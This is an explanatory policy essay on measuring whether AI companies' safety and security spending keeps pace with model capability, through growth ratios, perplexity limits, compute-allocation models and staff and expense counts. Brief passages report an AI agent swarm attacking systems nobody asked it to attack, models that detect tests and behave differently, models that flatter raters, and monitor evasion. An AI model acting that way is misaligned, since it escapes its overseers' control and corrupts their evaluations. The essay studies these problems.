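# How to test whether AI companies' safety and security keep pace with the capability of their models

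## The claim that protections are falling behind

People in AI policy disagree about whether the protections around advanced AI keep pace with what the models can do. The dispute concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can each handle many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about virology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think the models gain dangerous abilities faster than their makers learn to contain them. Others answer that the companies already spend heavily on protection, that the protections have become harder to break, and that AI itself will do much of the protecting. The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question, so everyone else has to argue from what the companies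 publish and from visible failures.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that record how strongly the parts of the model's network connect to one another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, which takes a great deal of compute: specialised chips, the software that runs on them and the data centres that house them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights has the model, and making that copy costs almost nothing by comparison.

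A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. They add others around it, such as filters on what users type and what the model returns, or monitoring of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight).

Safety concerns the harm a model does through misuse or malfunction, while security concerns what people do to the company, such as stealing the weights, sabotaging the code or leaking secrets from the inside. A company can be good at one and poor at the other, but poor security can undo good safety work. If a chatbot refuses every dangerous request but its weights are on a badly defended server, a thief can take them and train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues describe the same weakness in open-weight models, whose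 developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it. A thief with a stolen copy would be in much the same position.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of the claim is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems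 that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

One of Amodei's reasons concerns the speed of capabilities and the other a single event, so neither is a measurement of protections. His argument depends on his view of what researchers could achieve with extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have taught researchers little about how a dangerous model goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes that another year or two of study, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who doubts that alignment research (the work of making models behave as their developers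 intend) would progress much in a year or two can accept both of his reasons and still reject his conclusion.

Others in the industry have voiced similar concerns to Amodei's. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were more guarded than Amodei. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, in a passage excerpted by the blogger Manton Reece in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei's essay within a day that he too thought "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026). He also promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

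A broader group wrote in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) that "investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts". The document came out of a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries, and its contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the claim is hard to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders. But the sentence includes no figure for safety spending. The meeting's stated aim was to drive more investment into safety research, and many of the participants do that research for a living.

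The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, contains the most cautious version of the claim. It concludes that current techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient". This is weaker than Amodei's statement, though people often cite the two as if they were the same. Protections are falling behind only if the gap between them and capability is growing, and they can be insufficient whether it is growing or shrinking. The report's evidence also stops in December 2025, before the acceleration that changed Amodei's mind. The two expert documents are not independent either, because Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and several of the writers worked on both.

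There is an economic reason to expect such a gap. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that developers do not bear the full consequences of the risks they take, because much of the harm AI can do falls on third parties, and that a company delaying a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The heads of AI companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may become necessary and that no single company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These incentives make underinvestment in protections likely, but they do not show how large it is or whether a particular company has resisted the pressure.

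### The replies

Anthropic disputes that it has neglected protection. Amodei wrote in the September essay that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. He did not quantify the fraction, and "efforts" could mean staff, money, compute or managers' attention. He also listed costly decisions, which are more concrete evidence. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), he said Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. A delay is better evidence than an unquantified claim because it costs revenue. But only Anthropic knows when Mythos was ready to sell, and so for how much of the four months it gave up sales.

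The safeguards themselves have improved, and independent evidence supports the companies on this. Bengio and colleagues found in the safety report that attacks meant to extract harmful answers from a model have become harder to carry out, although their success rate remained relatively high. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who calls the best that Anthropic has to offer "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. Bengio and colleagues in the Singapore group were more concerned about the present, writing that models with biological and chemical skills beyond those of PhD-level experts on some tests were reaching users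 with safeguards that people can consistently get around.

A further reply is that AI will do much of the safety work. In his follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If that is right, protection may also become cheaper. A company whose models run its safety tests could buy more testing with a smaller part of its budget, and an outsider who watched only the budget would mistake the improvement for a decline. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, but they list this among the problems. When one model checks another, the people in charge may struggle to verify the checking. The same automation also speeds up capability research,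 so it closes the gap only if safety work gains more from it than capability work does.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower race. He also asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Amodei does argue that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his warning does not go against his company's interests, though it can appear to. Karpf does not think the danger is imaginary, and he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes it worse. His objection is a reason to give less weight to what a chief executive says about safety, whether it is a warning or a reassurance.

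### Inputs, protections and results

People on the two sides often don't address each other's claims, because some are looking at inputs, some at protections and some at results. Inputs are the staff, money and compute that a company puts into safety and security. Protections are the defences in place, measured for example by how capable a thief they could stop, or how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer out of the company's model. Results are what happens in the world, above all incidents. The sentence from Singapore about investment concerns inputs, "improving but insufficient" is a verdict on protections, and Amodei's swarm of agents is a result.

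The three are only loosely linked. Suppose that a developer doubles its safety research staff, and the new researchers spend a year improving a method for detecting deception in models. Meanwhile, the company's own coding agents keep full access to its internal servers, because restricting them would slow the engineers down. An agent that goes wrong can still do as much damage as before. The remedy is to follow an old rule of computer security and give each agent only the access its task requires, which depends more on a decision by management than on researchers. Cases like this seem to be common. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Singapore document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not help enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

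Results can also mislead. A year without a known theft of model weights may mean that the defences are strong, that no competent thief tried, or that a theft went unnoticed.

### Why outsiders need indicators

Inspecting the protections directly would be better than looking at the inputs, but in most cases outsiders can't. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. The companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Almost no one else can afford to build a comparable model to study, because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to an estimate cited in the safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

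Companies publish long documents about their models, but they decide what goes into them. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and concludes that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

Full access would not remove the difficulty either. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power can often state how likely a system is to fail, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, and some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. According to the Singapore document by Bengio and colleagues, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was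 aligned. So people inside the companies also rely on indicators, though they have better ones. An indicator is a public number or fact that stands in for something nobody can observe directly, such as the number of safety staff standing in for the care a company takes.

Indicators are subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to steer by it. As long as nobody ranks AI companies by the number of their safety staff, that number is probably some indication of effort. Once journalists, investors or regulators reward a high number, a company has a reason to count its content moderators as safety staff, which raises the figure without improving the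 protections. Improving an indicator without improving the thing it stands for is called gaming, and it can happen without dishonesty. A manager who sincerely wants a good score and moves people from work that isn't counted to work that is produces the same effect. The pattern also occurs within AI research, where a model trained to win the approval of human raters can end up flattering them. Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore document that the field's standard tests of capability are regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated".

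## Turning the claim into a comparison that can fail

The claim that protections are "falling behind" is too vague to refute, but it can be restated as three comparisons that could turn out to be false. The investment claim is that a company's inputs to safety and security grow more slowly than its inputs to capability. The required-level claim is that the protection in place is weaker than the company's most capable model requires. The harm-rate claim is that the models do more damage per use than they used to.

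### One company, three verdicts

The three claims can disagree about the same company in the same year. The figures below describe an invented one.

| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute (units) | 100 | 400 |
| Safety share of research compute | 8% | 6% |
| Safety compute (units) | 8 | 24 |
| Actions by the company's AI agents | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Harmful incidents | 20 | 60 |
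| Incidents per billion actions | 20 | 12 |

To test the investment claim, divide the growth in the logarithm of the safety input by the growth in the logarithm of the capability input:

growth ratio = ln(S₁ / S₀) ÷ ln(C₁ / C₀)

Here S is the safety input, C is the capability input, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. If both inputs grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio is 1. If capability is growing and the ratio is below 1, the investment claim is true. The units cancel, so the formula works even when one input is in dollars and the other in chip-hours.

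The invented company tripled its safety compute while its research compute quadrupled. Its growth ratio is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79, so each doubling of research compute came with a 1.73-fold rise in safety compute. The company's claim that it tripled safety compute and a critic's claim that it cut safety's share by a quarter would both be true. When total research compute is growing, a fall in safety's share always means a ratio below 1, so an outsider can tell this from the share at the two dates alone. Excluding safety compute from the research total lowers the ratio only slightly, to 0.78.

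The harm-rate claim is false for the same company. Incidents tripled, but use of the agents grew fivefold, so the rate fell from 20 to 12 incidents per billion actions. Total harm still rose, and a rate calculated from many small incidents gives little warning of a rare disaster.

The table doesn't settle the required-level claim, because the protection a model needs may rise in steps. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and lists the stronger protections required at each one. Suppose the company's model could not help a novice make a biological weapon in January and still cannot in December. The company then needs no new protection against that danger, and a growth ratio of 0.79 has done no harm. If the model instead crossed the threshold in June, the company immediately needs filters that withstand determined attackers, and perhaps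 a higher RAND security level. RAND, a research organisation, defines these levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop. If those defences are not ready, the company falls short even if it increased its safety compute tenfold, for a growth ratio of 1.66.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the starting level was adequate. A company that devotes a thousandth of its compute to safety and keeps that share constant scores 1. Nor does the ratio measure what the input achieves, which matters if AI makes safety testing much cheaper. It is still worth calculating, because it needs only two numbers at two dates and budgets usually change before defences do. A ratio below 1 is a reason to examine the protections themselves, but they still need examining if it is above 1.

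### Choosing a measure of capability

Research compute is an input, so an outsider who wants to compare protection with what the models can do needs a separate measure of capability. The possible measures give quite different results.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Regulators like it because they can count it before a model is tested, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains. He also said that the threshold, used alone, had left the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident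 outside the rules. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the compute figure includes the later stages of training, so it is not low because those stages were left out. A commenter there pointed out that the strongest models may have used more than the threshold, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

If algorithms drive progress, using training compute to measure capability makes a company look better protected than it is. Suppose safety spending rises by half while compute per model stays flat. The denominator of the growth ratio is then ln 1, or zero, so safety appears to be infinitely far ahead, however much more dangerous the new model is.

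A task time horizon comes closer to what people worry about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, usually with a 50% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists time horizons among the indicators worth following in real time. A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, though not necessarily twice as dangerous. The measure is hard to keep up in practice because testers must keep supplying tasks longer than the best model can manage. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

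Composite indices combine many tests into one score and are meant to stay useful for longer. On one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scored about 154. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Someone asking how much faster protections must now improve would therefore get an answer more than twice as large by using the index instead of the time horizon.

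An index score also cannot go into the growth ratio. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Money and hours have one, but the points of a composite index do not. Suppose a company raises its safety spending by half while its best model goes from 120 points to 150. The growth ratio is ln 1.5 / ln 1.25, or about 1.8, and safety seems to be well ahead. If the designers of the index had set every score 100 points lower, the same 30-point gain would be from 20 to 50, the ratio would be about 0.44, and safety would seem to be far behind. So with an index it is better to compare points gained with doublings of safety spending, and to watch whether the number of points gained per doubling rises.

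In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The important distance is therefore between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach, and nobody knows what that lowest loss is.

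### The dispute over limits based on loss

In November 2026 the two leading developers argued about loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and build shared safety standards on it. He published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. His case rests on the view that intelligence comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a great deal of data, and that most AI techniques only harness the result of this simpler process. If he is right, loss has an advantage over every benchmark, because a fall in loss can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

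Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and expecting the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse as well. The proposal turns the required-level claim into a rule that names a level of capability and the protection needed to go beyond it, so anyone with the figures could tell if a company broke the rule.

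OpenAI's own curve shows that the loss can miss large gains in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model came almost three years afterwards and was far more capable. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that.

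Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One problem with loss is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped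 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's explanation is that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly strong, but a high loss does not show that a model is weak, and a safety limit would need it to.

Companies can also game the number easily. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder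 to detect. Larsen and colleagues also think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at a time.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a rule meant to give protections time to catch up could increase the need for them.

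Anthropic has its own reasons to dislike the rule. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, so its models would reach a naive common limit first. But outsiders support the objection about reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when their perplexity stays the same. Their scores on the Epoch index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

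Halving the speed would still help a lot in gaining time for protections, so Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party runs it. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data, which would deal with the differences in tokens. They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms during a pause and use them all once it ended, or that someone would leak or steal them. They therefore prefer rules that also restrict the build-up of unused algorithmic progress.

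Kaplan doesn't reject limits altogether. According to Faisal, he wants companies to track three other things alongside loss: capability after all training is complete, models' ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of the work of building models, and our progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. The ability to evade monitors is the most useful of these for testing whether protections keep pace, because it tests a capability directly against a safeguard. With loss, someone still has to work out what protection a given value requires.

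### How much safety compute would be enough

There is no particular reason to count equal growth as keeping up, as the growth ratio does. A better standard would start from how much danger a unit of safety work removes and what that unit costs. The economist Li Gan builds a model of this kind in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) to study where a developer should find extra compute for safety and when to use it.

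The model covers a single developer during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Throughout, the developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), counts as safety research the work on alignment, on understanding what happens inside a model, and on testing. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its probability per month is

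hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 to S halves all later hazard. Slower capability research therefore lowers risk by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but raises it by leaving people exposed to each level for longer.

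Gan took the main risk judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Larsen and colleagues' forecasting group. At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, or 25% in a milder version. A regulator may not delay any milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the developer. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because, in the model, half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute.

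If customers give up all the extra compute and the shares stay constant, that allowance allows a safety share of 14.77%, almost three times the original. Using more of it early does more good, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later and customers lose less while the models are still weak. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51% if it started at 75%, or to 14% if it started at 25%. Also cutting capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point under the best rule that Gan tested.

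Whether the compute for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens to the research compute when the takeoff ends. If customers can use all of it, their share rises to 95%. They then lose a lot from any delay in finishing, so it is better for them to give up the safety compute now and leave the research alone. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some compute too. The answer changes when the customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5%. It also changes if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute to begin with, and Gan notes that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was not for paying customers.

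Gan presents these figures as consequences of the example's assumptions, not as estimates of real risk. The model has a regulator who can see every use of compute and enforce limits on it, a developer with no interests of its own, and a danger that ends with the takeoff. The result also depends on safety research being productive. If that research produced less than about 16% of the learning Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers, because the slower pace would mostly prolong exposure to the danger. Amodei's case for a slowdown depends on a similar judgment about what researchers could learn in the extra time.

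Gan's model assumes that the speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, which bears directly on the investment claim. If the invented company's 8% and 6% were shares of all its compute, its safety research would progress about 7.5% more slowly at the end of the year than at the start, even though its compute tripled. Someone who thinks the amount matters would expect the research to speed up. Until somebody measures which view is closer to the truth, a growth ratio of 0.79 is compatible with safety research either slowing down or speeding up.

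The 14.77% figure is the largest constant share of compute that a chosen limit on customers' losses allows. It doesn't make a developer safe, since even the better-timed version leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. Gan also cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and others asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's figure is lower on a comparable basis, at about 23% of the compute that doesn't serve customers.

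### Five questions to ask of any indicator

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on one definitive metric. This helps only if the signals have different faults, and five questions can reveal those faults.

1. Does it track protection? Imagine that a company's defences got worse, and ask whether the number would move. Safety compute would stay the same if managers gave coding agents free access to the company's servers. A test of how long attackers need to get past the safeguards would respond if the safeguards weakened.

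2. Who produces it? OpenAI and Anthropic each calculated their own loss curve, on their own data, and decided for themselves when to publish it. An outside tester with a shared set of data would have less reason to favour either company.

3. What is the cheapest way to game it? For a safety share it is relabelling, because work that makes a model follow instructions better makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same problem when they tried to define the capability work that a slowdown should restrict. They chose to count doubtful cases as capability work, and anyone calculating a safety share would do well to follow them.

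4. Is there a comparable series over time? A claim about falling behind needs figures from at least two dates, with the same definitions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the allocation of compute but gives only a snapshot, and one snapshot cannot yield a growth ratio.

5. What does misreporting cost? A company that puts a false figure in a securities filing risks lawsuits and fines. A loosely defined figure in a blog post is much safer for the company, since few people could prove it wrong. Amodei's unquantified "substantial fraction" carries almost no such cost.

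## Counting staff, money and publications

To test the investment claim, an outsider needs to know the size of a company's safety effort at two dates. The most natural things to count are the people who work on safety, the money they cost and the research they publish. These counts are easy to understand but depend heavily on what the person counting includes.

### How outsiders count safety staff

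The simplest source is a statement by the company. The company can see its own payroll, but it chooses the date and the definition, and it has more reason to publish a number when it is flattering. Questionnaires are somewhat better, because an outside group can ask every company the same question and publish the refusals next to the answers. Companies can still interpret "safety" as they like if the questionnaire doesn't define it.

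Job advertisements show where a company plans to grow. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was looking for analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Advertisements like these are good evidence of which dangers a company will pay people to work on, but poor evidence of how many people it has. One advertisement can cover several vacancies, or only replace someone who left. A safety team with high turnover will also advertise more than one with low turnover.

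Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn come closest to a full count of staff. A researcher can count the current employees whose job titles or descriptions mention alignment, safeguards or security. This misses people who have no profile and people with vague titles, such as "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to many of their researchers and engineers, whatever they work on.

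An outsider can estimate the number of missing people with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a profile search finds 60 safety researchers at a company. The author lists of the company's safety papers give 40 current employees, and 24 of those are also among the 60. The profile search therefore found 24 out of 40, or 60%, of a group that the researcher had identified in another way. If it also found 60% of the whole team, the team has 100 people. In general,

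N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. The formula assumes that people on one list are no likelier than their colleagues to be on the other. This is doubtful, because researchers who publish probably also keep up their profiles. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. The method works even less well for security staff, who seldom write papers and may not want thieves to know what they guard.

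Calculating the share of staff who work on safety also requires a total headcount. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's registration filing. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing because its share offering is expected only next year, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI belong to much larger groups, whose published headcounts include staff who work on advertising or rockets. Dividing their safety staff by the group's headcount would give a tiny, meaningless share, so outsiders have to estimate both the number of safety staff and the total AI staff at these developers.

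### Anthropic's 5 to 10%

Anthropic once published a benchmark for its own staffing, saying it expected to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees working on security to meet its security standard. With 5,300 employees, that is 265 to 530 people. The standard is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a safety framework in which the company commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it has measures that keep the risk acceptable.

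A range like this is useful because the company set it in advance and an outsider can compare it with a later count. But it was a forecast of the staff needed to meet the standard, not a promise to hire them. Anthropic could meet the standard with 4% of its staff working on security, or have 12% and still have its weights stolen through one badly configured server.

The share can also leave the range even if the security team and the model weights it protects stay the same. If 400 of the 5,300 employees worked in security, the share would be 7.5%. If Anthropic then hired 3,000 engineers and salespeople and nobody for security, it would drop to 4.8%. That drop would still matter somewhat, because every new employee adds an account that an attacker could break into and may be another insider with access to secrets.

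Anthropic's May 2025 report on putting the standard into practice lists "resourcing" among its security measures, alongside monitoring and audits, so that report is the natural place to look for a staff share from that time. The company has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the later version, it commits to publishing risk reports, with some redactions, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The 5 to 10% figure is a current yardstick only if the version in force repeats it. It would be most useful for testing the company if each risk report gave the number of security staff, how they were defined and the date of the count.

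### What reclassification does

A hypothetical company employs 1,000 people, of whom 50 do safety research or test models for dangerous abilities, so 5% of its staff work on safety. If it also counts the people who write the rules for its products and the moderators who review reported accounts, the safety staff rise to 120 and the share to 12%, without the company hiring anyone or changing anyone's job.

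The wider definition can be honest, since moderators do stop some misuse and a company with hundreds of millions of users needs many of them. But moderators can't tell whether a model is deceiving its developers, and how many a company employs depends mostly on how many customers it has. The worst errors come from changing the definition between two dates, as in this example, where the company has grown to 1,500 people a year later.

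| | First year | Second year | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 1,500 | |
| Safety staff, narrow definition | 50 (5%) | 60 (4%) | 0.45 |
| Safety staff, wide definition | 120 (12%) | 150 (10%) | 0.55 |
| Narrow in the first year, wide in the second | 50 (5%) | 150 (10%) | 2.71 |

If the company sticks to either definition, the growth ratio of safety staff to all staff is below 1 and safety is falling behind. If it switched definitions between the two dates, it could announce that safety staff had tripled and their share had doubled. An outsider can guard against this by asking for separate counts of research, testing, security, policy and moderation staff at both dates, then adding up the same jobs each time.

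### What the accounts show

Spending figures avoid some of the problems with job titles because accountants have rules for classifying expenses, though those rules weren't written with AI safety in mind. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies for which it could find enough data. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

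| Share of operating expenses | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

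The figures for Anthropic are rougher than the others because Epoch AI pieced them together from press reports in The Information. The company expected to lose $5.2 billion (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. A gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Training models cost $4.1 billion, according to the reports. Epoch AI attributed the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else, and it calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

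None of the categories is for safety, and safety spending is probably spread over all of them. A safety researcher's salary is a staff cost, and their experiments use research compute. A filter that checks every customer's conversation uses compute for serving customers, and the fee for an outside audit goes under other costs. The reported share of spending on safety therefore depends heavily on which total is used. If a tenth of Anthropic's $2.9 billion had gone to safety staff, the company could correctly have reported either 10% of that category or 3% of its expenses.

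Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is a more reliable source than press reports because errors in it carry legal risk. EconoTimes reports that it gives personnel expenses of $3.152 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Parekh extracted quarterly compute costs from it for the period from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points, including $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, but no sum for safety or security.

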